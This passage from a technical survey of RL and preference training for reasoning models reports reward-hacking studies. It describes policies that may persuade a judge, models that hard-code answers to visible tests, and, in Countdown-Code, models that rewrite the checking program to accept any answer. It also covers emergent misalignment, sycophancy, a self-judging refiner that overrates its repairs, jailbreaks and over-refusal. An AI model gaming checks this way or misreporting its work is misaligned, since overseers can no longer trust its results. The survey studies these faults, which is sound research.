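Masking also requires knowing which text reveals the answer. Numbers, code and names are easy to find, but the key idea of a proof is harder to find because it has no fixed form.

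### Ranking traces when the checker can't

GRPO gets no signal from a group whose traces are all right or all wrong, though some traces may be better reasoned than others. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the checker for mixed groups and has a language model compare traces in pairs for uniform ones.

With eight traces, comparing every pair takes 28 judgements. The cheaper version compares each new trace with the best, median and worst so far, for a total of 18. Since traces then face different opponents, counting wins would be unfair. The method instead fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each trace a strength $\beta$ and sets the probability that trace $i$ beats trace $j$ to

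$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

A trace whose strength is 1 higher than another's has a 73% chance of beating it. The strengths are then rescaled so that the best trace gets a reward of 1 and the worst gets 0.

Zhou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model. The table shows its average score in percent on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

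| Source of reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Checker only | 46.3 |
| Judge scores each trace separately, all groups | 47.3 |
| Judge compares pairs, all groups | 51.6 |
| Checker; judge scores traces separately in uniform groups | 51.3 |
| Checker; judge compares all pairs in uniform groups | 53.5 |
| Checker; judge makes the reduced comparisons in uniform groups | 53.9 |

Pairwise comparison worked better than separate scores, and keeping the checker where it worked was better than using the judge everywhere. The method also generated about half as many traces per update, because it kept uniform groups instead of discarding them and sampling replacements. That saving does not count the computation used by the judge, which had 685 billion parameters. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning from a much stronger model. Smaller judges also brought large gains, but even the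 smallest had 122 billion parameters.

Using a judge creates a new loophole, because a trace can earn a reward by looking better. In one of Zhou and colleagues' own examples, the problem is to find how many different scores are possible in a ten-question quiz with changing points. The answer is 27. One trace gives 41 as a guess. The other extrapolates from small cases that there are twice as many scores as questions, and gives 20. The judge, which is given the correct answer, preferred the second trace because 20 is closer and the trace showed some reasoning. But the pattern holds only for up to three questions. With four questions there are nine possible scores, not eight. Training would reinforce an invented pattern that only looked like careful work.

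The rescaling adds to the problem because it can turn a nearly random ranking into full-sized rewards. Strengths of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 become rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, just as strengths of 2, 1 and 0 do. In a group of wrong traces, the most persuasive one gets the same reward that a correct trace gets elsewhere. Traces in mixed groups still have to pass the checker, and accuracy on the benchmarks kept rising, so the benefit outweighed any exploitation in these runs. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the model learned to persuade the judge.

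### Unsettled questions of reward design

It is unclear whether a step scorer helps when a reliable checker is available. A fair experiment would compare the checker alone, the checker with a learned step scorer, and the checker with step values estimated from sampled continuations. Each setup should use the same total computation, including that used by the scorer and all continuations. The runs should continue well past the point where the step score stops tracking accuracy, because exploitation takes time to develop.

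FAPO's gains might come from penalizing bad reasoning or from weakening the reward on some correct traces. Giving the same penalty to an equal number of randomly chosen correct traces would show which explanation is right. To test whether replay reinforces flawed reasoning, one replay store could drop traces that a judge finds flawed, while another drops the same number at random from the same problems. People who don't know which store was used should grade the trained models' solutions.

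The decisive test for SMEPO is to replace the numbers in the visible solution with wrong ones. If the trained model's answers follow the wrong numbers, it has learned to copy. If they don't, and most groups in the original run contained only correct answers, missing gradients would be the better explanation.

Testing whether a policy exploits its judge requires judges not used in training. Researchers could save traces from early and late in a run, pair them by correctness, and ask human experts and a model from another family which trace in each pair they prefer. If only the training judge increasingly prefers the late traces, the policy has learned to exploit that judge's weaknesses. Repeating the run with the policy as its own judge would show how much of *Reasoning Arena*'s gain depends on using a stronger model as the judge.

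## Preference and safety training with search or off-policy data

A program can check a mathematical answer, but not whether a summary is clear or a refusal is justified. Alignment training, which tries to make a model helpful and harmless, therefore takes its reward from human judgements or from a model that imitates them. A search or a long training run can raise that reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes, and there is no exact check to catch this.

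In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a judge scored a model's answers against a rubric (a written list of criteria), and a separate "gold" score stood in for true quality. When the model was trained on medical questions, both scores improved at first. Around step 240 the gold score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

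Researchers have tested most search and off-policy methods on mathematics and code. The evidence on preference and safety training comes from fewer experiments, many of them on small or old models.

### Learning from fixed comparisons

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) usually compares whole answers, though Xie and colleagues applied it to steps in a search tree. People or a model compare two answers to the same prompt and record which is better. DPO's loss comes from the same equation as OAPL's, with a fixed reference model in place of the policy that generated the data. The value $V^\star$ in that equation depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when DPO subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. The Bradley–Terry model converts this difference into the probability of the recorded choice, and DPO trains the policy to maximize that probability. It generates no text during training.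 The comparisons are usually off-policy, because other models or an earlier version of the policy wrote the answers, and they stay the same while the policy changes. DPO has no importance ratio to correct for this, and in theory it doesn't need one, since the equation holds for every answer, whichever model wrote it.

Preference data constrain only the answers they contain. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers both start with a probability of 0.010. If training lowers the preferred one to 0.008 and the rejected one to 0.002, the difference between their log-ratios rises from 0 to 1.39. The loss falls even though both answers have become less likely and the lost probability has moved to answers outside the data.

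### Online against offline training

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested how much the fixed data matter in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. All runs used IPO, a loss related to DPO. The offline runs trained on stored pairs. The online runs trained on pairs that the current policy had just written, ranked by a preference model trained on the stored pairs. Online training therefore had no extra information about what people prefer.

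Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training of 770-million-parameter policies on summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, at equal KL divergence from the starting model. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" model replaced human raters, both in labelling the stored pairs and in judging the results. Quality rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the starting model. Online training generally gave better answers at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak on all four tasks, although only the offline runs had a search over training settings.

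They then tested several explanations:

- **Coverage.** Online training sees more varied answers. The researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on the result. The gap remained on three tasks and nearly closed on chat. A little shuffling did no harm, so the data only have to be roughly on-policy.
- **Quality of the answers.** The stored answers might be too poor to learn from. But offline training on pairs from the finished online policy barely improved on the starting model. Pairs from near the starting model's own distribution worked better.
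- **Quality of the learned reward.** The preference model ranked pairs more accurately than the offline policies did. But more accurate ranking didn't go with better writing, and the offline policies ranked the stored pairs better than the online policies while producing worse answers.

The shuffled data are also evidence against the third explanation, because the preference model had labelled them. Offline training had the same labels as online training and still did worse on most tasks. The gap persisted with larger policies and with a loss that doesn't contrast two answers. In every setting, the preferred answers in the stored data became less likely during training, most clearly in the offline runs, as in the example above.

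The experiment used small T5 models and measured quality by agreement with another model. It is good evidence that the order and freshness of data matter, but weak evidence about how large the gap would be for a current system with human raters.

### Accepting stale tokens

If roughly on-policy data are good enough, correcting slightly old data might preserve most of the benefit of fresh sampling. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, propose a correction called SIS, which tests each stored token instead of generating a new one. SIS accepts a token with probability $w/M$, where $w$ is the token's importance ratio and $M$ is the largest ratio among the old model's ten most likely tokens at that position. An accepted token gets a weight of 1, while a rejected token stays in the update with its usual weight.

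Suppose the old model gave tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, while the current model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The ratios of current to old probability are 1.6 and 0.4, so SIS accepts every A and a quarter of the Bs. The accepted tokens are then 80% A and 20% B, which matches the current model's probabilities.

The correction avoids bias only for the accepted tokens, although Li and colleagues conclude that it adds none at all. Because the rejected Bs stay in the update, B has an average weight of 0.55 instead of 0.4, and A has a weight of 1 instead of 1.6. SIS in effect moves the weights towards 1, which reduces noise but adds some bias, as clipping does.

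With Qwen3-8B-Base, SIS raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 49.1% to 52.6% with GRPO and from 51.2% to 55.1% with DAPO. CISPO without SIS reached 54.4%. On questions that required searching, the gains ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 points across models and objectives. The paper's benchmarks cover only mathematics and search, so it provides no direct evidence about preference or safety training, although its subtitle refers to alignment.

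### STAIR: searching for safe answers

Safety training often teaches a model to refuse harmful requests immediately. A jailbreak, a prompt that disguises a harmful request, can avoid triggering the refusal. In *STAIR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to reason about the risks before answering, using MCTS to find good reasoning steps.

They first fine-tuned the model on 20,000 answers that GPT-4o had rewritten as titled steps followed by a final answer. The model then searched over such steps and rated its own final answers for helpfulness $H$ and safety $S$, each from −1 to 1. The search combined the ratings as

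$$R = S\cdot H + 2S = S(H+2).$$

Since $H+2$ is always positive, every safe answer scores above every unsafe one. Helpfulness raises the score of a safe answer and lowers that of an unsafe one:

| Final answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and helpful | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Plain refusal | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Harmful but useless | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Detailed harmful instructions | −1 | 1 | −3 |

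The rule also favours caution in doubtful cases. A plain refusal scores 1, so it outscores even the most helpful answer if that answer's safety rating is below 1/3.

After each search, the researchers paired better and worse steps that continued the same text and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The updated model then searched again on new prompts. They ran three rounds, each with 5,000 safety and 5,000 helpfulness prompts, and added jailbreaks in the last two. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. SACPO is an earlier method that applies DPO in two stages to balance safety and helpfulness.

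| Training | Resistance to jailbreaks (0 to 1) | Toxic requests refused (%) | Wins against GPT-4 on helpfulness (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 47.9 | 25.6 | 85.6 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 0.51 | 54.8 | 15.3 | 84.2 |
| SACPO | 0.73 | 58.5 | 20.4 | 86.5 |
| STAIR, fine-tuning only | 0.65 | 50.7 | 31.2 | 86.1 |
| STAIR, round 1 | 0.70 | 58.0 | 34.5 | 86.8 |
| STAIR, round 2 | 0.80 | 69.0 | 36.2 | 87.3 |
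| STAIR, round 3 | 0.88 | 69.9 | 38.7 | 87.6 |

STAIR improved both safety and helpfulness, while DPO on fixed preference pairs improved safety somewhat but lost much of the model's helpfulness. More than half of STAIR's improvement against jailbreaks, and about three-quarters with Qwen2-7B, came from the initial fine-tuning, before any search.

Fresh data clearly improved resistance to jailbreaks, which reached 0.88 after three rounds of search and training, compared with 0.73 when the researchers searched once on all the prompts and trained on the result. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' result, here on a larger model and a safety task. Pairing steps instead of whole answers helped less, raising resistance after one round from 0.67 to 0.70. Both kinds of pair came from the same search trees, so the comparison doesn't show whether independent sampling would have worked as well.

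On a test of how models handle private information, Llama's score with STAIR fell from 0.80 after round 1 to 0.74 after round 3, and Qwen's fell from 0.86 to 0.76 in round 3 alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute SACPO's much larger fall on this test to refusing harmless questions, and the STAIR models may have begun to refuse them too.

### SPaR: pairs that differ only where it matters

In *SPaR*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) paired a failed answer with a corrected version of the same answer, because two independent answers can differ in many ways unrelated to which is better. For example, if the instruction is to end a story with a certain sentence, one sample might retell Little Red Riding Hood and another Hansel and Gretel, so a preference between them gives little information about the ending.

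One copy of the model, the actor, writes answers. Another, the refiner, picks out those that break an instruction and tries to repair them. Since a single attempt often fails, the refiner builds a tree of successive revisions, using breadth-first or depth-first search rather than MCTS, and judges each revision until it finds a correct answer. The actor trains with DPO on the original and repaired answers, and the refiner trains on its successful repairs and on judgements that agreed with a majority vote.

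Over three rounds of SPaR training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 77.9% to 81.8% on IFEval, which uses a program to check instructions such as a required number of words. It rose from 63.5% to 68.8% on FollowBench, which also tests style and content. Self-Rewarding, which builds its preference pairs from independent samples, reached 79.3% on IFEval and 67.0% on FollowBench. Without the tree search, SPaR scored 2.0 points lower on the strictest IFEval measure and 1.7 points lower on FollowBench.

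A small experiment supports the reason for using repaired answers. Cheng and colleagues trained a model to begin and end stories with given sentences. Its accuracy improved when both answers in each training pair told the same story, but fell below its starting level when they told different stories.

The refiner also came to overestimate its success at repairs. On 200 test answers, its success rate rose from 73.5% to 79.0% as judged by GPT-4o, but from 71.0% to 90.5% as judged by the refiner itself after its third round of training. IFEval's programmed checks show, however, that the actor did improve.

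### Writing under one prompt, training under another

Developers can use inoculation prompting when they know that a reward can be exploited but can't fix it. They change the training prompt to ask for the bad behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. They added an instruction such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" to each training prompt, then removed it for evaluation. The resulting models hard-coded answers less often than models trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions tested, they also wrote correct programs more often than before training, even though every training example hard-coded the answer.

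Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that the prompt makes the behaviour less surprising, so fine-tuning changes the model's general behaviour less. For example, if the model gives a cheating token a probability of 0.01 under the ordinary prompt and 0.9 under the inoculation prompt, the inoculation prompt reduces the fine-tuning gradient on that token's logit from 0.99 to 0.10.

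In emergent misalignment, narrow training, for instance on insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other situations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this effect on three datasets, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

Recontextualization, a reinforcement learning method that Azarbal and colleagues introduced in 2025, samples answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. This trains the model to behave well even when cheating is allowed. If the model cheats anyway and earns a reward, the update links the cheating mainly to the permissive prompt.

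The data are off-policy even if the weights haven't changed, because the model writes the answers under the first prompt and is trained on them under the second. Guide-GRPO's hints create the same mismatch. If the model wrote its answers under the permissive prompt as well, the data would be on-policy for that prompt.

The main measured benefits of inoculation come from supervised fine-tuning. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model hard-coded answers to 96.3% of new programming problems after ordinary fine-tuning on cheats. With inoculation and some clean examples mixed in, it hard-coded answers to 4.9% and solved 65.4% correctly. The rate of sycophancy, measured as agreeing with a user's wrong answer, fell only from 29.8% to 17.7%, and it hardly changed in a second model. For reinforcement learning, Africa and Holmes cite a 2026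 study by Wong and colleagues that found only partial protection against reward hacking. They also report that Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude models, which shows that the method is practical but not how much it helped.

The method has several costs and limits:

- **The behaviour remains available.** When users typed the inoculation prompt or a close variant, the 27B model hard-coded 75.6% of problems, compared with 31.5% for the model before fine-tuning.
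- **Developers must know the fault in advance.** They also need a prompt that brings it out. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such prompts often failed to do so, possibly because the models refused harmful requests.
- **Wording matters.** Wichers and colleagues found that changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the prompt much less effective against sycophancy.
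- **Longer training may weaken the protection.** Their preliminary experiments suggested this for hard-coding and for toxic replies.

Africa and Holmes address the first problem by replacing the English prompt with a new token, which they train beforehand and delete before release. On dangerous sports advice, typing the English prompt made an ordinarily inoculated Qwen model give misaligned answers 32% of the time, compared with 0.1% with the deleted token. The token gave almost no protection on sycophancy. An attacker with access to the weights could recover much of the bad behaviour in two of the three models, so the method hides the behaviour without removing it.

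*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a related approach. It labels training data by how the data was evaluated, so that the model can learn what stronger oversight would reward. The evidence for this approach so far comes from two deliberately small experiments.

### Does on-policy training forget less?

Alignment training usually comes after a model has learned many other skills, and it can damage them. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared four training methods on science questions. Two were on-policy, meaning they trained on the current model's own answers, and two used fixed data. One method of each kind also learned from bad answers. At the same accuracy on the new task, the on-policy methods preserved more of the model's earlier abilities, whether or not they used bad answers. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, and on-policy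 training reached the same accuracy with less divergence.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that on-policy data mattered more than the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. Fine-tuning on answers the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, so using the model's own text isn't enough. Regenerating the answers during training caused little or no forgetting, and accuracy matched or exceeded that of ordinary fine-tuning.

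One reason may be that imitation also teaches style. Suppose "yes" and "correct" are equally good answers, but every example uses "correct". Fine-tuning on these examples makes "yes" less likely, while a reward for correctness is the same for both. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves that, in a simple linear model with one-token answers, fitting such style preferences can make the model wrong on questions it used to answer correctly. Exact policy gradients avoid this if the model starts with no preference between the two wordings, but real language models seldom start that way.

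The comparisons support the claim that on-policy training tends to cause less forgetting than imitation for the same gain. It can still cause large losses, as it did for the specialist models in Wang and colleagues' study of distillation.

### Faults inherited from the source

Imported text can also teach unwanted behaviour. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which a model must write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. The model can edit the problem file and the program that checks the answer, so it can pass by cheating. A hidden check records whether the expression solves the original problem.

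The training data came from about 16,000 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 15,599 passed the visible check and were kept. About 1.2% of the kept solutions were cheats, which o4-mini sometimes wrote when it couldn't find a real solution. Student models trained first on the kept solutions and then with GRPO, which used the visible check as the reward.

Two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without the imported solutions, and several others did so only with them. These other models hardly cheated at all after fine-tuning but began to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B ended with cheating rates above 96%. Llama-3.1-8B never started cheating. The cheating also spread to ordinary programming problems.

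This comparison changes two things at once, because the models without imported solutions had no fine-tuning. A second, more specific experiment used 2,000 examples in every run and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. The models with 5% started cheating latest, and two of the three also cheated less in the end.

The student models seem to have inherited both the tendency to cheat and a particular way of doing it. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the checking program to accept any answer. A smaller Qwen model that learned to cheat on its own changed the target number instead.

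Ordinary monitoring between the two stages could easily have missed the fault, because it was rare in the data and almost invisible until reinforcement learning rewarded it. The hidden check could have removed the roughly 190 cheats before training. Preference and safety data have no such check, so a developer would have to rely on another fallible judge to find similar faults.

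## Whether the gains are real and whether they are new abilities

A higher score after training can mean that the model answers more reliably, that it solves problems it previously could not solve in any feasible number of attempts, or that the method learns more from the same amount of computation. Papers often fail to distinguish these claims, although each needs its own measurement.

| Claim | Measurement |
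|---|---|
| More reliable answers | Accuracy from a single attempt (pass@1), averaged over many samples |
| Newly solvable problems | Pass@k at a large k, on the same problems before and after training |
| Faster learning | Accuracy at equal total computation |

Suppose a starting model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Pass@1 has risen from 5% to 54%, while pass@256 has fallen from almost 100% to 60%. Most users would prefer the trained model, even though it can no longer solve four of the problems.

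Whether a problem counts as newly solvable depends on the number of attempts, because a language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability. The true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2% after 256 failed attempts with no successes, and about 0.04% after 8,192.

### The argument that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write, without adding new ones. Their argument has four premises:

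1. If a model can solve a problem, a large number of attempts will include a correct solution, so pass@k at large k measures what the model can solve.
2. Trained models score higher than their starting models at small k but lower at large k.
3. The starting model also solves nearly every problem that the trained model solves.
4. The starting model was already likely to write the trained model's solutions.

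They found the crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with several model families. On Minerva, a test of university-level science and mathematics, a 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. The six reinforcement learning algorithms they compared gave similar results. Sampling 32 traces instead of 8 per problem during training raised pass@k slightly, but the starting model still overtook the trained one.

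Distillation was the exception. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces had a higher pass@k than its starting model at every k measured. This fits the argument, because those traces came from a different model.

The evidence for the fourth premise is the weakest. It uses perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens in a text. On two AIME problems, the starting model gave the trained model's answers perplexities as low as those of its own most typical answers. But one very unlikely step barely changes the perplexity of a long solution. If a model assigns every token in a 5,000-token solution a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.111. If it instead assigns one crucial token a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises only to 1.114, yet the model would almost never write that solution.

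### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can reach a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Guessing probably helps the model more before training than after, because its answers vary more before training. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that final answers became less varied after training in every comparison, even in models whose individual tokens had become more varied.

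Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the traces that reached the correct answer on problems a model solved less than 5% of the time. On grade-school problems, the starting model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. Guessing doesn't explain most of these successes, but a dozen AIME problems is a small sample.

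The programming results are harder to dismiss as luck because a program must pass a whole set of tests, although weak tests let wrong programs through. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites work in which expanding the HumanEval benchmark's tests 80-fold lowered pass@k by up to 19.3–28.9%. Yue and colleagues still found the crossover when they used the expanded tests.

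### ProRL and longer training

Another objection is that most of these training runs were short. ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, and its developers concluded that this expanded what the model could solve. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes the training, which used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and took about 16,000 GPU hours. A small KL penalty kept the model near a reference copy. When progress stalled, the developers replaced the reference with a recent version of the model and restarted the optimizer.

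The average score, which measures reliability, rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of marker.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues tested whether a later ProRL version of the model could solve problems that the starting model could not. They gave both models up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and up to 16,384 at some other tasks, then compared the results problem by problem.

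| Problems solved by | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1,349 | 1,039 |
| Only the ProRL model | 9 | 39 |
| Only the starting model | 62 | 113 |
| Neither | 127 | 666 |

Some of these differences are due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average will fail all 8,192 attempts 37% of the time. But if the two models were equally capable, chance would produce about as many gains as losses, and here losses outnumber gains 3.6 to 1.

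Results varied by task. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, training raised accuracy with one attempt from 12% to 96%, but the base and trained models both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, an earlier ProRL version scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the base model 40%. On three other tasks, including another form of graph colouring, that version still led at the largest number of attempts tested. The model therefore seems to have gained some abilities from prolonged training, mostly outside mathematics, but to have lost access to more solutions than it gained.

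ProRL started from a model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Its comparison therefore measures what further reinforcement learning adds to a distilled model, where there may be less left to discover than in an ordinary pretrained model.

### Newer evidence

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls at large k but dispute what this means. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, raising $p$ slightly improves pass@k at the rate

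$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]=k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

At $k=256$ and $p=1/8$, this rate is practically zero, so when the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, pass@256 on that problem usually can hardly improve. Ordinary training still updates the model on such problems, which makes its most common solutions more likely and can make rare solutions to other problems less likely.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over a mathematics dataset. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times became solvable, mostly early in training, but the model lost more problems than it gained. Wu, Xuan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a different model. Between steps 30 and 300, the number of olympiad problems gained fell from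 13 to 5, while the number lost rose from 22 to 61.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues then put most of the weight on problems with few or no successes. Their method, BBG, can learn from a group of eight failures because it gives each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average. The table shows pass@256, in percent, for BBG and for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method.

| Benchmark | Starting model | REINFORCE | BBG |
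|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

BBG also raised pass@1 by 2.5 to 12.7 points, so a model can become more reliable without losing coverage. The evidence that BBG added new abilities is much weaker. On three benchmarks, pass@256 barely differed from the starting model's, and the gain on AIME was three problems.

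Ritter and colleagues report a clearer exception. On mathematics competitions from 2025, both OAPL and ordinary GRPO had higher average pass@k than the starting model at every k from 1 to 256. On one of the competitions, OAPL's lead over the starting model grew with k. Off-policy training can't fully explain these results, because GRPO used nearly fresh data. The problems may have been hard enough that even 256 attempts left room for improvement, in which case the starting model could still overtake them at a larger k.

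Other 2026 papers remain divided. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" a model's abilities, after Qwen3-14B's pass@1 rose by 2.1 points but its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a 30-problem test, that fall would be one problem. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed the model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors, which supports the view that training sharpens existing abilities, for that one skill.

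On the other side, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can improve simple skills until the model can combine them into solutions it could not write before. For example, if a problem needs five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts. Training that raises each step to 90% raises the success rate to 59%, even though the model could already do every step occasionally. People may agree on these facts and still disagree about whether to call the change sharpening or a new ability.

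*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that problems of suitable difficulty can provide the missing signal. The smaller graphs provided it for Prakash and Buvanesh's puzzle. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes the compatible view that training mostly sharpens what a model already does well, but may add new behaviour on tasks at the edge of its ability.

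### Whether search and outside solutions escape the argument

A search guided by the model still chooses among steps the model proposes, but it can reach solutions that independent sampling would almost never find. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right a quarter of the time, so a complete attempt succeeds about once in a million tries. If a reliable check identifies the right step each time, the search needs about 40 proposals on average. Training on the result could then let the model solve the problem in one attempt.

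The advantage of search depends on checking intermediate steps, which a final-answer reward doesn't do. With that check, what a model can learn depends less on whether it can sample a full solution in one pass, though the model's own limits remain.

The published results for language models mostly show better reliability. *DeepSearch* reports a gain in average accuracy, and LATR improved pass@1 more than pass@8. Neither result shows whether the trained model could solve problems that thousands of ordinary attempts would fail to solve.

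The argument doesn't apply to an outside solution, since the student model doesn't have to find it. Wu, Xuan and colleagues compared SFT with *DAPO*'s reinforcement learning, using the same starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the same dataset. The table shows pass@256 in percent.

| Benchmark | Starting model | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
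| MATH-500 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| Minerva | 63.2 | 66.9 | 55.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2 | 81.8 | 72.9 |

SFT matched or exceeded the starting model on every benchmark. But with one attempt on Minerva, reinforcement learning scored 40.8% and SFT scored 36.0%, so the better method depends on how many attempts a user can make. On OlympiadBench, SFT gained 49 problems but lost 25.

Using a teacher does not guarantee wider coverage. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, on-policy distillation left the share of problems solved in 64 attempts almost unchanged, perhaps because the student still wrote all the text.

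Partial solutions are an intermediate case. Qu and colleagues report that POPE, which uses them to guide training, solved 10% more of the hard training problems than standard training when each model had 16 attempts. The starting model had failed each of these problems 128 times, so this is good evidence that guidance made some of them solvable in a practical number of attempts. A stronger test would give the starting model thousands of attempts at the same problems.

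### How much noise a small test contains

One AIME paper has 15 problems, and the usual benchmark combines a year's two papers into 30. If a model scores 50% in a single run, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/30}$, or about 9 percentage points. Many published gains are between 1 and 3 percentage points.

Averaging many attempts per problem reduces the noise from sampling, but not the uncertainty from having only 30 problems. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, repeated runs will give 50% every time, but another 30 problems of the same kind could easily give 40% or 60%. Testing two models on the same problems makes the comparison between them less uncertain, because both face the same easy and hard ones.

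Results also vary between training runs, so a single run can show a clear gain that another reverses. After Pan corrected the random seeds, SAN and its variants led by 2.6 to 4.2 points with one ordering of the training data and trailed by 1.4 to 2.4 points with another.

Reporting only the best checkpoint can inflate a score by as much as many published gains. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each measured score has an independent error of 2 points, the highest will be about 3 points too high on average. Evaluation settings can matter even more. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the rule for extracting the final answer can change MATH scores by up to 10 points.

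### Leaked problems and random rewards

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether models had already seen benchmark problems. They gave each model the first 60% of each problem and counted how often it completed the rest word for word. The table gives the percentage of problems completed this way.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
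| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, so it had clearly memorized many of them. Much of the research on outside solutions and replay uses this model, and its higher benchmark scores after training could come from better recall of answers or from better reasoning. Memorization is less of a concern for the results on Minerva and AIME 2025.

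Random rewards have a similar effect on the same model. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 21.4 points from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Other model families gained little. A random reward is as likely to go to a wrong answer as to a right one, so it contains no information about how to solve the problem.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to memorized answers. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards steadily improved performance, while random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve it. Formatting explains some of the improvement on MATH-500. The standard chat format had lowered the untrained model's score, and training mostly restored it to what the model scored without that format.

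Two other studies suggest that memorization isn't the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping turns random rewards into a systematic change in entropy. It also argues that its training data do not overlap with the model's listed sources, but such a list can't rule out copies in general web text, so the word-for-word completions are stronger evidence about leakage. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, a fully open model, on identical stored traces and random rewards. One checkpoint improved more than the other, so the effect depends partly on what the model had learned beforehand.

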